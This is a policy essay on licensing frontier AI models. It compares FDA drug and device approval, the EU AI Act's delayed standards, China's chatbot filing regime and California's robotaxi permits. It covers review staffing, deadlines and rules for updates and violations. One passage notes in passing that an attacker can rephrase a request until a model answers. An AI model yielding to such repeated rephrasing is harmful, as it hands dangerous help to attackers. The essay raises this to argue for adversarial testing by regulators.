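Both problems apply to new frontier models, which are few and may each have dangerous abilities that no earlier model had. An agency should therefore review them individually, but it could still develop a backlog. If it received five models a month and decided on four, 12 would be waiting after a year, and the next applicant would wait three months. Raschka's estimate of the lead that the best closed models had over open-weight ones was also three months. The agency could prevent the backlog by making one more decision a month, so for frontier models, hiring enough evaluators is a better solution than a general rule.

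Class approval could still be useful for lower-risk releases, such as a smaller version of a model the agency has already approved. But drone rules depend on weight, height and location, which a pilot can measure and an inspector can check. AI has no equivalent measure of danger, so the agency would probably have to define the class by similarity to an approved model, much as the FAA did with summary grants. Developers would then have a reason to describe a new model as a minor variation on an old one, and a series of small variations could add up to a very different model. The agency should therefore compare each release with the last model it tested itself, rather than with the previous release.

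## Setting deadlines, fees and standards before the duty starts

An agency that reviews every frontier model individually needs evaluators in place before the first application arrives, a deadline for its decisions, a rule for what happens if it misses that deadline, and a written standard that tells applicants what they have to prove. The United States took from 1938 to 1992 to put all of these in place for new drugs. The European Union allowed about two years to do the same for high-risk AI systems, then postponed the duty six days before it was due to start.

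### Reversing the default for drugs

Under the 1938 law, a company with a new drug needed an application that the government had "permitted to become effective", as a lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court in 1973. The application took effect automatically if officials did not object within 60 days, so nobody at the FDA had to approve the drug.

Companies filed more than 6,000 applications, or about 13 a week, in the law's first nine years, according to FDA's *Part III Drugs and Foods Under 1938 Act and Its Amendments*. A reviewer who needed more time could tell the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, did this repeatedly to keep thalidomide off the American market.

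In the *Drug Amendments of 1962*, Congress barred companies from selling a new drug until the FDA approved it. Before then, they could sell it if the agency did not object in time. The Act gave the FDA 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing, but it set no consequence for missing the deadline, so an overdue decision kept the drug off the market.

The same Act set a standard of proof by requiring a company to show with "substantial evidence" that its drug worked. Congress defined this as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. The agency could refuse a drug only on grounds listed in the law, but it had to refuse if it had "insufficient information" to judge the drug's safety.

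The 180-day limit had little effect by itself. In 1987 the average new drug took 33 months to be approved, according to GAO's *FDA Drug Approval* (1995).

### Exchanging fees for faster decisions

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies for reviews. In return, the agency accepted targets, starting with a decision on 90 percent of applications within 12 months (Harvard News Office, 2008). The target is now 10 months for most drugs and six for drugs that promise a real advance. The FDA can meet a target without approving the drug if it sends the company a letter listing the problems with the application.

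The 1962 default probably helped make this bargain possible. Companies had a reason to pay for more reviewers because an unreviewed drug earned nothing, whereas under the 1938 default a shortage of reviewers would have helped them.

| Year | Measure | Months to approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Average, new drug applications | 33 |
| 1992 | Average, new drug applications | 19 |
| 1993 | Median, standard drugs | 27 |
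| 2001 | Median, standard drugs | 14 |
| 2024 | Median, novel drugs | 11.7 |

The last figure comes from Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Median Review Time Remains Less Than One Year*. The table mixes averages with medians and covers different groups of drugs, so its figures do not form a single trend. But approval times were already falling before the fees could have paid for many reviewers, so the fees cannot explain the whole improvement.

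The fees probably explain a good part of the improvement in approval times. GAO's *Food And Drug Administration* (2002) found that they let the FDA increase its review staff from about 1,300 to 2,300 between 1993 and 2001. A *Health Affairs* study mentioned in HBW Insight's *Rx Withdrawals* found that approval times depended on how much money the agency had, not on where it came from. Taxes could therefore have paid for the same improvement, but legislatures do not usually raise an agency's budget just because it receives more applications.

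The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024) describes how these fees work. Congress sets a total for the first year of each five-year period, $1.15 billion in fiscal 2023, and a formula then adjusts it for inflation and workload. The FDA may collect the fees only if Congress keeps its own funding above a fixed level, so that fees add to public money instead of replacing it. Even so, the fees' share of the cost of drug review rose from 7 percent in 1993 to 75 percent in 2023.

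The FDA's early drug review fees depended too much on the number of applications. Between 1998 and 2002, the agency collected about $57 million less than it had expected because companies filed fewer applications, while other review work grew. Congress has since moved most of the charge to an annual fee on drugs already on the market.

The arrangement also had drawbacks. GAO found that the FDA spent a shrinking share of its budget on food safety, medical devices and its other work, and that its drug reviewers were leaving at higher rates than similar staff in other health agencies.

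No law obliges the FDA to meet its targets (KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*). The pressure comes from Congress having to renew the FDA's authority to collect fees every five years. Without renewal, the FDA could lose three-quarters of its review money, so it has a strong reason to keep the companies that pay the fees satisfied. It negotiates the next set of targets with those companies, and Congress has generally accepted the result unchanged. The current authority expires on 30 September 2027, and the FDA published its proposal for the following five years in August 2026 (Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*).

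The FDA has mostly met the review targets it agreed to in return for fees. Its *Performance Report to Congress* shows that the agency met all ten targets for applications from fiscal 2024 and was on course to meet eight for 2025. But fees do not protect an agency from every disruption. An investment bank found that the FDA missed 11 percent of its deadlines in the third quarter of 2025, up from an average of 4 percent, and linked the rise partly to strain inside the agency (Becker's, *FDA drug delays rise in Q3*).

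### Did deadlines lead to worse decisions?

Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, reported in March 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later. The FDA found errors in his data, and he published corrected figures that July. Of the 88 drugs approved close to a deadline, 15 percent later received a severe warning or left the market, compared with 5 percent of 226 other drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The threefold difference rests on about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so reclassifying a few could change it a lot.

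Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, suggest that one reason for the pattern is that everybody notices a missed deadline at once, while a poor decision may take years to show. They also found signs that reviews suffer most in their last stage, when officials decide what warnings a drug should carry.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli retested the link in *Time Enough for Safety*, using corrected data and more controls, and found it "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so the agency had a stake in this answer, much as Carpenter did in his.

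Later research shows that officials rush even when no law requires it. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) examined drug approvals in the United States, Europe and Asia. Nearly 19 percent came in December, more than double the average for other months, with smaller surges at the ends of months and before national holidays. Drugs approved during these surges had more reports of serious side effects. The economists could not tell whether patients were worse off overall, because they could not measure the benefit of getting a useful drug sooner.

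Data on market withdrawals are also inconclusive. GAO calculated that 3.10 percent of drugs approved in the eight years before the fees were later withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 3.47 percent of those approved in the eight years after. The rise was much larger between drugs approved in 1993–1996 and those approved in 1997–2000, from 1.56 to 5.34 percent, but the FDA objected that a handful of drugs could account for the increase.

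Deadlines clearly bunch decisions together. They plausibly make some decisions worse too, but the evidence does not settle that. An AI licensing agency could reduce the risk by spreading its deadlines through the year and allowing one short extension when a named test is unfinished. It could also retest models it approved on the last day allowed, much as Cohen and colleagues proposed re-examining drugs approved in busy periods.

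### The EU's missing standards

The EU AI Act requires a "conformity assessment" before a company sells a high-risk AI system, such as software that screens job applicants. The company checks the system against the Act's requirements on matters such as training data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. It then writes up the evidence, signs a declaration that the system complies, and adds the CE mark, which is also used on European products such as toys and lifts.

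For most stand-alone systems, the company does all this itself, so no official can block the sale in advance. Some biometric systems, and AI inside products such as medical devices, may need a certificate from an independent, accredited assessor known as a notified body. For those systems, the Act works like pre-approval, except that the notified body decides instead of a government office.

The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which is about as vague as India's "under-tested". Technical standards were supposed to supply the detail, and a company that followed them would be presumed to comply. In 2023 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies to finish them by April 2025, but they missed that date. Many governments were also late in setting up the authorities that accredit assessors. The late standards made the shortage of assessors worse, because a company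 selling certain biometric systems can assess itself only if it applies the official standards, and otherwise needs an accredited assessor.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a postponement in its Digital Omnibus package. Under the first version, the duty would have started once standards were available (Foxxe Labs' *Digital Omnibus Could Push EU AI Act High-Risk Compliance to December 2027*), or by a set date at the latest. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead (SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*). The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*).

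| High-risk AI systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone, for example in employment, education or migration | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Inside products that EU safety law already covers | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

One real reason for the delay was that the standards and guidelines were not ready. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* describes a wish to give them to companies before the requirements applied. But many companies wanted a delay anyway, and in July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause. The fixed dates also give companies the full postponement even if the standards arrive early, which the Commission's version would not have done. And the Omnibus eased other duties unrelated to the missing standards.

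It also banned some further uses of AI and, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), gave the EU's AI Office a larger enforcement role, so it did not benefit only industry. The missing standards most likely gave companies an argument that even supporters of the Act found hard to answer.

The delay also lets companies put more systems permanently outside the rules. The Act largely exempts systems already on the market when the duty starts, unless their makers change them significantly, and companies now have an extra 16 months to release stand-alone systems and 12 to release AI inside products.

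A licensing law could avoid this by starting the duty six months after the agency publishes its standards. It would also need a latest start date, and a basic standard in the statute that applies if the agency has published none by then. Otherwise, an unwilling government could block the duty by never publishing standards.

### The evaluators in 2026

CAISI, the American centre that would probably do the testing, lost its director in July 2026. Chris Fall resigned after three months in the job, and the head of CAISI's parent agency took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). By October, CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

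That month the company Scale AI published DualChem, the first benchmark from a partnership with the centre that began in February 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or bad purposes. Scale tested about 30 frontier models and found that they usually answered even when they recognised a question might be dangerous. This evidence is useful, but it took 20 months to produce and covers only one field. Somebody must also decide which score should block a release before the benchmark can serve as a standard of proof.

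Congress set aside about $10 million for the centre in 2024. The House discussion draft of June 2026 would give it $100 million a year, but Zweifel-Keegan notes in *A view from DC* that the draft includes no power to veto a release.

Britain's AI Security Institute is better established. In 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. It had tested more than 30 models in the roughly two years to the end of 2025. It also does a lot of research, and it has no power to block a model. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many are lawyers and policy specialists.

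An established licensing office can also stall, as the US export licensing bureau did. In fiscal 2023 it took an average of 38 days to process an application. In August 2025 Reuters reported that thousands of applications were stuck because of turmoil at the bureau, and an official called the backlog the longest in more than 30 years. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists the bureau among agencies due for "targeted investments", but more funding will help only if officials are willing to sign decisions.

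### How many reviewers an AI agency would need

The number of reviewers depends on three quantities:

> reviewers needed = releases per year × staff-weeks per review ÷ working weeks per reviewer

Suppose ten developers each release six models a year that need a licence. A full review takes 12 specialists six weeks, or 72 staff-weeks, and each specialist has 40 weeks a year for reviews after holidays, training and other duties. The agency needs 60 × 72 ÷ 40 = 108 reviewers. With 80, it could complete 44 reviews a year, and its backlog would grow by 16 models a year.

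These assumptions may be too low. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently, reported in November 2026 that Gemini 4 Neon was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks. At that pace, one developer would release about 30 models a year.

| Releases per year | Full reviews (72 staff-weeks) | Short reviews (12 staff-weeks) | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 0 | 108 |
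| 90 | 90 | 0 | 162 |
| 60 | 20 | 40 | 48 |
| 90 | 30 | 60 | 72 |

Short reviews for minor variations on an approved model save more staff time than any plausible efficiency drive, provided the agency checks that the variations are minor.

Busy periods require more staff than the yearly average. Four full reviews in seven weeks for one developer would occupy 41 people. An agency with 108 reviewers could handle two developers at that pace, but three would need 123.

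Money should not be the main obstacle. If each reviewer cost $400,000 a year, including computing power, 108 reviewers would cost $43 million a year, or $720,000 per review. By comparison, the FDA charged $4.3 million for an application with clinical data in fiscal 2025, according to RAPS's *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees*. Hiring would take longer than raising the money. An agency that started with 30 reviewers and added 20 a year would need four years to reach 108, so it should start with a narrow scope or hire well before the duty applies.

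Fees would also be riskier for an AI agency than for the FDA, because a few developers would pay nearly all of them. Congress could reduce those developers' influence by setting the fee formula in the statute instead of letting the agency negotiate it with them every five years.

### Deemed approval or deemed refusal

Even a well-staffed agency will miss some deadlines. Under deemed approval, a missed deadline counts as approval, as it did for drugs in 1938 and would for stablecoin issuers under the OCC's GENIUS Act rules. Under deemed refusal, it counts as a rejection, and the product stays blocked.

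| | Deemed approval | Deemed refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure it resists | Officials who stall, or leaders who want to block an industry quietly | Companies that want a quick release, or politicians who cut the budget to weaken the review |
| How officials can game it | Call applications incomplete, or refuse them on the last day | Do nothing |
| How applicants can game it | File many applications at once, or bury reviewers in data | Split a new model into "minor" changes that need no full review |
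| Who benefits from more reviewers | The public | The public and the applicants |

Although deemed approval looks stricter on the agency, it lets a government that dislikes the rule end it in practice, without repealing it, by cutting staff and letting the deadlines pass. Deemed refusal gives companies a reason to defend the agency's budget, but a hostile government can use it to keep a disfavoured company's model off the market.

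If the regulator misses its deadline for deciding on a frontier model, the default should depend on whether the developer can undo the release. Deemed approval is tolerable for hosted models whose earlier versions have passed a full review, because officials can still withdraw access. Publishing a model's weights can't be undone, so it should stay blocked until the regulator decides.

A developer whose release is blocked should be able to get a court order requiring a decision within days. Otherwise, officials could refuse the release by doing nothing. Refunding the fee when a decision is late is a weaker remedy, because it takes money from an agency that may be late because it has too few staff.

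## Handling updates and violations: AI approval systems still in force

An agency that approves a product must also handle later changes to it and any violations of the approval's terms. China's rules on generative AI, California's permits for driverless cars and the American system for medical devices all require approval before people can use certain AI products, and all three are still in force. They differ in which changes need new approval and in what officials can do when a company breaks the rules.

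### China's draft and final measures

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's launch. In July, the CAC and six other agencies issued a less strict final version, which took effect on 15 August. *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023) is an English translation of the draft, and AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) contains a translation of the final text.

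| | Draft, April 2023 | Final measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and internal use | Unclear | Exempt, if the public has no access |
| Security assessment and filing | Every public service, before launch | Public services that could sway opinion or mobilise people |
| Accuracy | Output must be "true and accurate" | Providers must take effective measures to improve accuracy |
| Forbidden output | Retrain the model within three months | Stop it, correct the model and report it, with no fixed deadline |
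| Penalties where other laws set none | Warnings, suspension or termination, and fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Warnings, orders to correct, and suspension |

Sun and Zeng attribute several of the changes to comments from legal experts, state-linked research institutes and companies such as Baidu and SenseTime in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*. The companies had a good argument against requiring accuracy, because language models produce false statements and no developer could have guaranteed true answers. But the regulators kept the requirement that output uphold "core socialist values".

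The draft had required a security assessment of every service offered to the public, so the final measures narrowed the duty, although Sun and Zeng present it as a new burden that balanced the lighter penalties. The final measures also dropped the word "before". Companies now had to file under a 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms, which gives them ten working days after launch to do so. On paper, China had reduced a pre-approval rule to something close to registration.

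### How filing works

In practice, the CAC still decides whether a chatbot can open to the public. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by the pseudonymous Bit Wise in the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes the process from interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024. A company first registers its algorithm, which is largely a formality. If the public will use the product, the company then makes a second, harder filing for large models. It submits its own safety assessment, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions, and gives provincial officials accounts so they can try the model. If the officials dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again.

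No company formally fails, because it can always try again, and the CAC publishes only the successes. Two leading scholars disagree about what to call this process. Angela Huyue Zhang calls it registration, while Matt Sheehan thinks officials turned registration into licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. Sheehan's description fits public chatbots better, because officials can keep one off the market for as long as they like. The repeated testing has no explicit legal basis, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (2026).

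A national standard has since made the tests more predictable. The version in force since November 2025, which CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026) translates, lists 31 risks, from inciting subversion to infringing copyright. It describes these tests:

- At least 90 percent of answers to a sample of 1,000 or more questions must contain none of the 31 risks.
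- The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of 300 or more questions that it ought to refuse.
- It must refuse no more than 5 percent of a similar sample that it ought to answer.

The questions the model should answer cover subjects such as China's political system and history, so a developer cannot pass by making it refuse anything political. The refusal rates appear in an appendix of reference methods, and the standard is formally a recommendation, but companies treat it as the benchmark for filing.

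Review usually takes two to five months, according to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*. Its reporter posed as a student founder and got quotes of 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000) from vendors who prepare the paperwork. A large company could easily pay these fees, but a start-up that had to restart the review might wait a year to launch.

The number of approved services has still grown quickly. The table combines figures from Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025), MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), which gives the latest official count.

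| Date | Services filed so far | New filings per month since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | |
| August 2024 | 188 | 16 |
| December 2024 | 302 | 29 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 37 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 50 |

The CAC probably could not have kept up if every product had needed the full process. An app that simply calls a model whose filing is already complete needs only a lighter registration with the local regulator, and 955 such apps had registered by the end of October 2026. This is class approval, like the FAA's general rules for drones.

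### Updates and violations in China

Under the national standard, developers must repeat their safety assessment in-house after "important" updates, a term the standard does not define, and keep the records. Companies can also change an official filing, but few seem to do so. In September and October 2026, the CAC recorded 133 new filings and one change. If each of the 1,245 services made one important update a year, there would be about 200 in two months, so officials are evidently not reviewing services again after most updates.

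DeepSeek's filings also suggest that a filing covers a service and that the developer can replace the model behind it. DeepSeek's first filing appeared in an official list in June 2024, seven months before the company released the model that made it famous, and it has made only a few filings in total.

Offering an existing product on new devices can require another filing. Apple completed a filing for its AI features on iPhones in July 2026 and a second in November to add iPads and MacBooks, according to ifeng's *Apple智能新增平板和笔记本场景备案，国行覆盖范围扩大* (2026). Changing the model probably matters more than changing the device, because a new model on the same phone could be more dangerous than the old model on a laptop.

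Officials can warn a company that breaks the rules, order it to correct the problem and, in serious cases or if it refuses, suspend the service. Bit Wise reports that officials also stay in contact with companies after launch, as they do with social media platforms. An app must display the filing or registration number of the model it uses, which makes unapproved products easier to spot. Apple also added a page to its developer site in November 2026 where developers declare their compliance for apps in mainland China, according to TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026).

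China may tighten its rules on updates to chatbots that imitate people. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* describes a draft that would require a company to do a new assessment when it launches or materially changes such functions, or when it passes a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. A user threshold makes sense because a chatbot that was harmless with a thousand users can influence many more people once it becomes popular.

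### Why China's rule has lasted

A company that disagrees with the CAC has little recourse. Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, no opposition party can promise repeal, and the press cannot campaign against the rule. The rule has therefore never faced a change of government or a serious court challenge, so its three years in force are weak evidence that a similar rule would last in a democracy.

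India's advisory covered "under-tested" models, a term no vaguer than the "public opinion properties" that China uses to define which services its rules cover, but Indian start-ups could complain in public, and ministers backed down within days. An American court would probably also object to China's procedure, because a company can wait indefinitely without receiving a refusal it could challenge.

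But political control is only part of the explanation, because the same government relaxes rules that become too burdensome. It softened the 2023 draft of its generative AI measures within three months. In spring 2024, it relaxed its security reviews of data exports, partly because officials could not keep up with the applications. The generative AI measures also exempted businesses' internal use from the start. Many local governments now subsidize companies that have completed a filing, so some companies profit from the system.

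Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, warns that an American safety review could grow into political control, as he thinks China's registry did. China's procedure did become stricter than the law's text. But its regulators wanted to control political content from the first draft, so the registry is not an example of a safety review turning into censorship. Loesel's warning applies best to statutes that let officials choose their own grounds for refusal.

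### California's permits for driverless cars

In 2012, California's legislature authorised the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to regulate driverless cars. A company obtains a series of permits, and another agency, the Public Utilities Commission, controls passenger services.

| Stage | Agency | What the company may do |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | DMV | Drive on public roads with a trained person ready to take over |
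| Driverless testing | DMV | Test with nobody at the wheel |
| Deployment | DMV | Make the cars available to the public |
| Passenger service | Public Utilities Commission | Carry passengers and, with the right permit, charge them |

Within a stage, agencies can limit where, when and how the cars drive. In June 2022 the commission let Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, charge for driverless rides in part of San Francisco. Cruise could use up to 30 cars, only at night and in good weather, at no more than 30 miles an hour. In August 2023 the commission let Cruise and its rival Waymo charge for rides throughout the city at any hour.

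About a week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the agency investigated, and Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night.

On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then started to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The DMV said that Cruise first showed its officials video that ended before the dragging, and that they learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown them the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that Cruise staff had tried to play the full video but had connection problems, and that they had not told officials about the dragging.

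On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. Its main grounds were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV set no end date but told Cruise what it had to do to apply for reinstatement. Cruise kept its permit to test with safety drivers, so it could work on the problem. The suspension did not apply to Waymo, which had done nothing wrong and kept operating.

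Cruise then stopped running its driverless cars across the United States and updated the software in all 950. Its chief executive resigned in November, and in December it cut about a quarter of its staff. In 2024 it admitted giving federal investigators a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024, before Cruise had resumed public driverless rides in California.

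The suspension stopped one company without banning the technology, but it was crude. The DMV could ask Cruise to run fewer cars, as it did in August, or take all its driverless cars off the road, as it did in October. Rules the DMV adopted in April 2026 also let it limit a company's fleet size, locations, speed or driving in bad weather without suspending it, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

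The 2026 rules also make violations easier to detect. Police can send a manufacturer a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law, as CDLLife reports, and companies must report their cars' mileage and more of their collisions. Companies must also answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*.

Companies must provide a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough for its intended use. The state's rules now also allow heavy driverless trucks, which need up to 500,000 miles of testing, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements for robotaxis did not change.

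Test miles alone cannot show that a vehicle is safe. If something never happens in *n* independent trials, its true rate is no higher than 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. After 500,000 miles without a serious crash, a company could claim a rate below about one per 167,000 miles. The United States has about 1.2 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven, so showing that a vehicle was no deadlier would take about 250 million miles without a death. No company could drive that far before its first permit. Staged permits let companies gather the evidence gradually, while officials can still limit the damage.

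In California, a company needs DMV approval for larger changes to where and how its self-driving cars drive. In November 2025, for example, the DMV approved a much larger area for Waymo in the north and south of the state. Routine software updates have not generally needed a new permit, even though new software can make a car more dangerous on streets where the DMV has already approved it.

The permits have remained in force after a serious accident, but they have not yet faced a hostile government, because both governors since 2012 have been Democrats. The 2012 statute has also helped protect the system from stricter rules. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a 2023 bill against driverless trucks, he argued that the DMV already had enough authority, according to California Insider's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*.

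### Advance approval of changes to medical devices

The FDA has reviewed medical devices under the current system since 1976, through many changes of government. By July 2025, its public list included about 1,250 AI-enabled devices. About three-quarters were for radiology, such as software for finding tumours in scans. Most reached the market through "clearance", in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The riskiest devices need to go through a fuller approval process that requires more evidence.

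Companies normally have to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This discourages companies from improving AI software, because each retraining could require another application. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA approve predetermined change control plans, which cover specified future changes. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains that the FDA authorises these changes as part of the original application. The agency issued guidance for AI software in December 2024 and updated it in August 2025.

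According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan should describe the changes the company intends to make, explain how the company will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their effects, including new risks.

Suppose a company sells software that finds bleeding in brain scans and alerts a doctor. The FDA has cleared it for use on adults with scanners from two manufacturers. The company's plan allows it to retrain the software on more scans and to add a third manufacturer's scanners. Before either change, it must test the new version on 400 scans that show bleeding and 400 that do not, none of them used in training. The new version passes if the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of bleeds it finds is at least 90 percent, and if it raises false alarms on no more than 10 percent of the scans without bleeding.

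After retraining, the software finds 376 of the 400 bleeds, or 94 percent. The confidence interval starts at about 91 percent, so the company can release the update if the false alarms are also within the limit. On the third manufacturer's scanners, the software finds 372, or 93 percent, and passes because the interval starts just above 90 percent. If the plan had required only 100 scans with bleeding and the software had found 93, the interval would have started at about 86 percent and the company could not have released the change. The plan has to fix the number of scans in advance, because otherwise the company could keep adding scans until the software passed by luck.

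| Change | Does the company need a new application? |
|---|---|
| Retrain on more adult scans | No, if the new version passes |
| Add the third manufacturer's scanners | No, if it passes on scans from those machines |
| Use the software for children | Yes, because the plan covers only adults |
| Diagnose strokes caused by clots | Yes, because this is a new medical use |

If an update fails the test, the company must keep the old version or apply for approval of the new one. Selling a device with a significant change that the plan does not cover is illegal, and the FDA can seek a recall or take the company to court.

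The law also prevents one series of small changes from becoming the starting point for the next. A company that wants to show that a new device is equivalent to one with a change control plan must compare the new device with the version the FDA reviewed, not a version the maker later changed under the plan.

The main weakness is that the plan relies on the company to run the tests and keep accurate records, which the FDA may not see unless it inspects. But the FDA has at least agreed in advance what counts as passing, whereas a Chinese developer decides for itself whether an update is important enough to reassess.

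### Applying these methods to general-purpose models

Regulators approve medical devices for specific uses and driverless cars for specific roads. But people can use a general-purpose model for almost anything, so no developer could list every use in an application for approval. China avoids this problem by listing forbidden outputs instead. An American or European agency could do the same for a few extreme dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

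It would need much stricter tests, though. A 90 percent pass mark may be tolerable in tests for rude or inaccurate answers, but not in tests for working instructions for a weapon. Even if a model passed all 1,000 questions, its true failure rate could be as high as three in 1,000, by the same calculation as for the test miles. An attacker could also keep rephrasing a request until the model answered, so agencies would need skilled people to try to break the safeguards, as well as a fixed set of questions.

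Staged permission suits models that run on the developer's own servers. The agency could first give access to vetted testers, then to selected organisations, then to the public. Each stage would produce evidence about accidents and unexpected behaviour, and the agency could return the model to an earlier stage. Publishing the weights should be the last stage, because nobody can reverse it.

But early stages would reveal less about deliberate misuse. Even a small fleet of driverless cars meets ordinary traffic, while a model's first hundred vetted customers are unlikely to include anyone planning an attack. An uneventful trial among trusted customers should therefore not count as proof that the public version is safe.

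Restrictions short of a ban also work well for hosted models. An agency could order a developer to switch off one function, slow down automated use or limit a risky ability to verified customers. It could also order the developer to restore the last approved version. This option matters because suspending a model could stop work at thousands of businesses, a wider disruption than robotaxi passengers having to find another ride. Developers should have to keep the last approved version ready.

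Misreporting should be a separate ground for suspension, as it was for Cruise. An agency will depend on developers to report what goes wrong in their systems. If concealment carried no penalty of its own, a developer might reasonably prefer to hide an incident and argue later that the model was safe anyway.

Advance approval of changes is the hardest feature to transfer to general-purpose AI models. The brain-scan software has one task, so a company can measure whether an update does it better. A developer usually updates a general-purpose model to improve many abilities at once, and some of those improvements may be dangerous. A change plan for such a model would have to set limits on danger, perhaps by allowing updates if scores on every required danger test stayed below a fixed level and the developer gave the model no new tools or wider access.

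Such a plan would work for security fixes, stronger safeguards and smaller, cheaper versions of an approved model. It would work poorly for a newly trained, more capable model, which might have a dangerous ability that nobody thought to test for when the agency approved the plan. Plans should also expire after a few months, so that the agency can add tests for newly discovered dangers.

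## Keeping political support

Rules for updates and violations matter only while the licensing law stays in force. Companies that fail to stop a law rarely give up once it has passed, and they can ask the next government to repeal it, cut the agency's budget or add exemptions. The people the law protects are harder to organise because nobody knows whether a blocked drug would have poisoned them, while a drug company knows how much a refusal costs it.

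### Who defends a rule once it exists

In *Reforms at Risk*, the political scientist Eric Patashnik studied what happened after the United States passed reforms in taxes, farm subsidies, airlines and other fields. He found that reforms last when they break up the old arrangement and create groups with a stake in the new one. For example, a company that has hired staff or built a business around a reform loses money if the reform ends. Political scientists call this positive feedback.

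The general public seldom becomes such a group, because each person gains too little to campaign. Patashnik and Zelizer point out in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* that when reforms with thinly spread benefits last, it is often because somebody earns money by providing a service under them. An AI licence would create business for testing laboratories, auditors and lawyers, who would probably join the licence holders in defending it.

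Political support also depends on when costs and benefits arrive. Workers began paying the American Social Security tax in 1937, but the first monthly pensions were not due until 1942. This left the programme so vulnerable that Congress brought the pensions forward to 1940. An AI licence would have a worse version of this problem, because companies would pay for it at once, while its main benefit, preventing attacks, would be hard to see.

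Patashnik and Zelizer also cite research finding that spending programmes had about a 1 percent chance of ending in each of their first ten years, so roughly one in ten would end within a decade. A licensing rule is probably less secure, since it imposes costs on companies instead of paying them.

A regulator can also defend itself if people trust it. Carpenter argues in *Reputation and Power* that the FDA's reputation for competence and vigilance has been the main source of its power over a rich industry, but has also limited that power. A politician who weakens a trusted agency risks being blamed for the next bad drug. But an agency known for vigilance has more to lose from one bad approval. *Drug Kingpin*, a review of the book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, praises much of the history but finds it less useful for understanding what motivates regulators.

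In the Harvard Gazette's *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010), Carpenter calls Frances Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide "the most vivid event in building" the FDA's reputation. Americans could see what she had prevented because thousands of children in Europe and Australia were born with severe defects. An AI regulator will rarely have such visible evidence. If it blocks a model everywhere, nobody will see what the model would have done, so the agency would have to earn trust through the quality of its tests.

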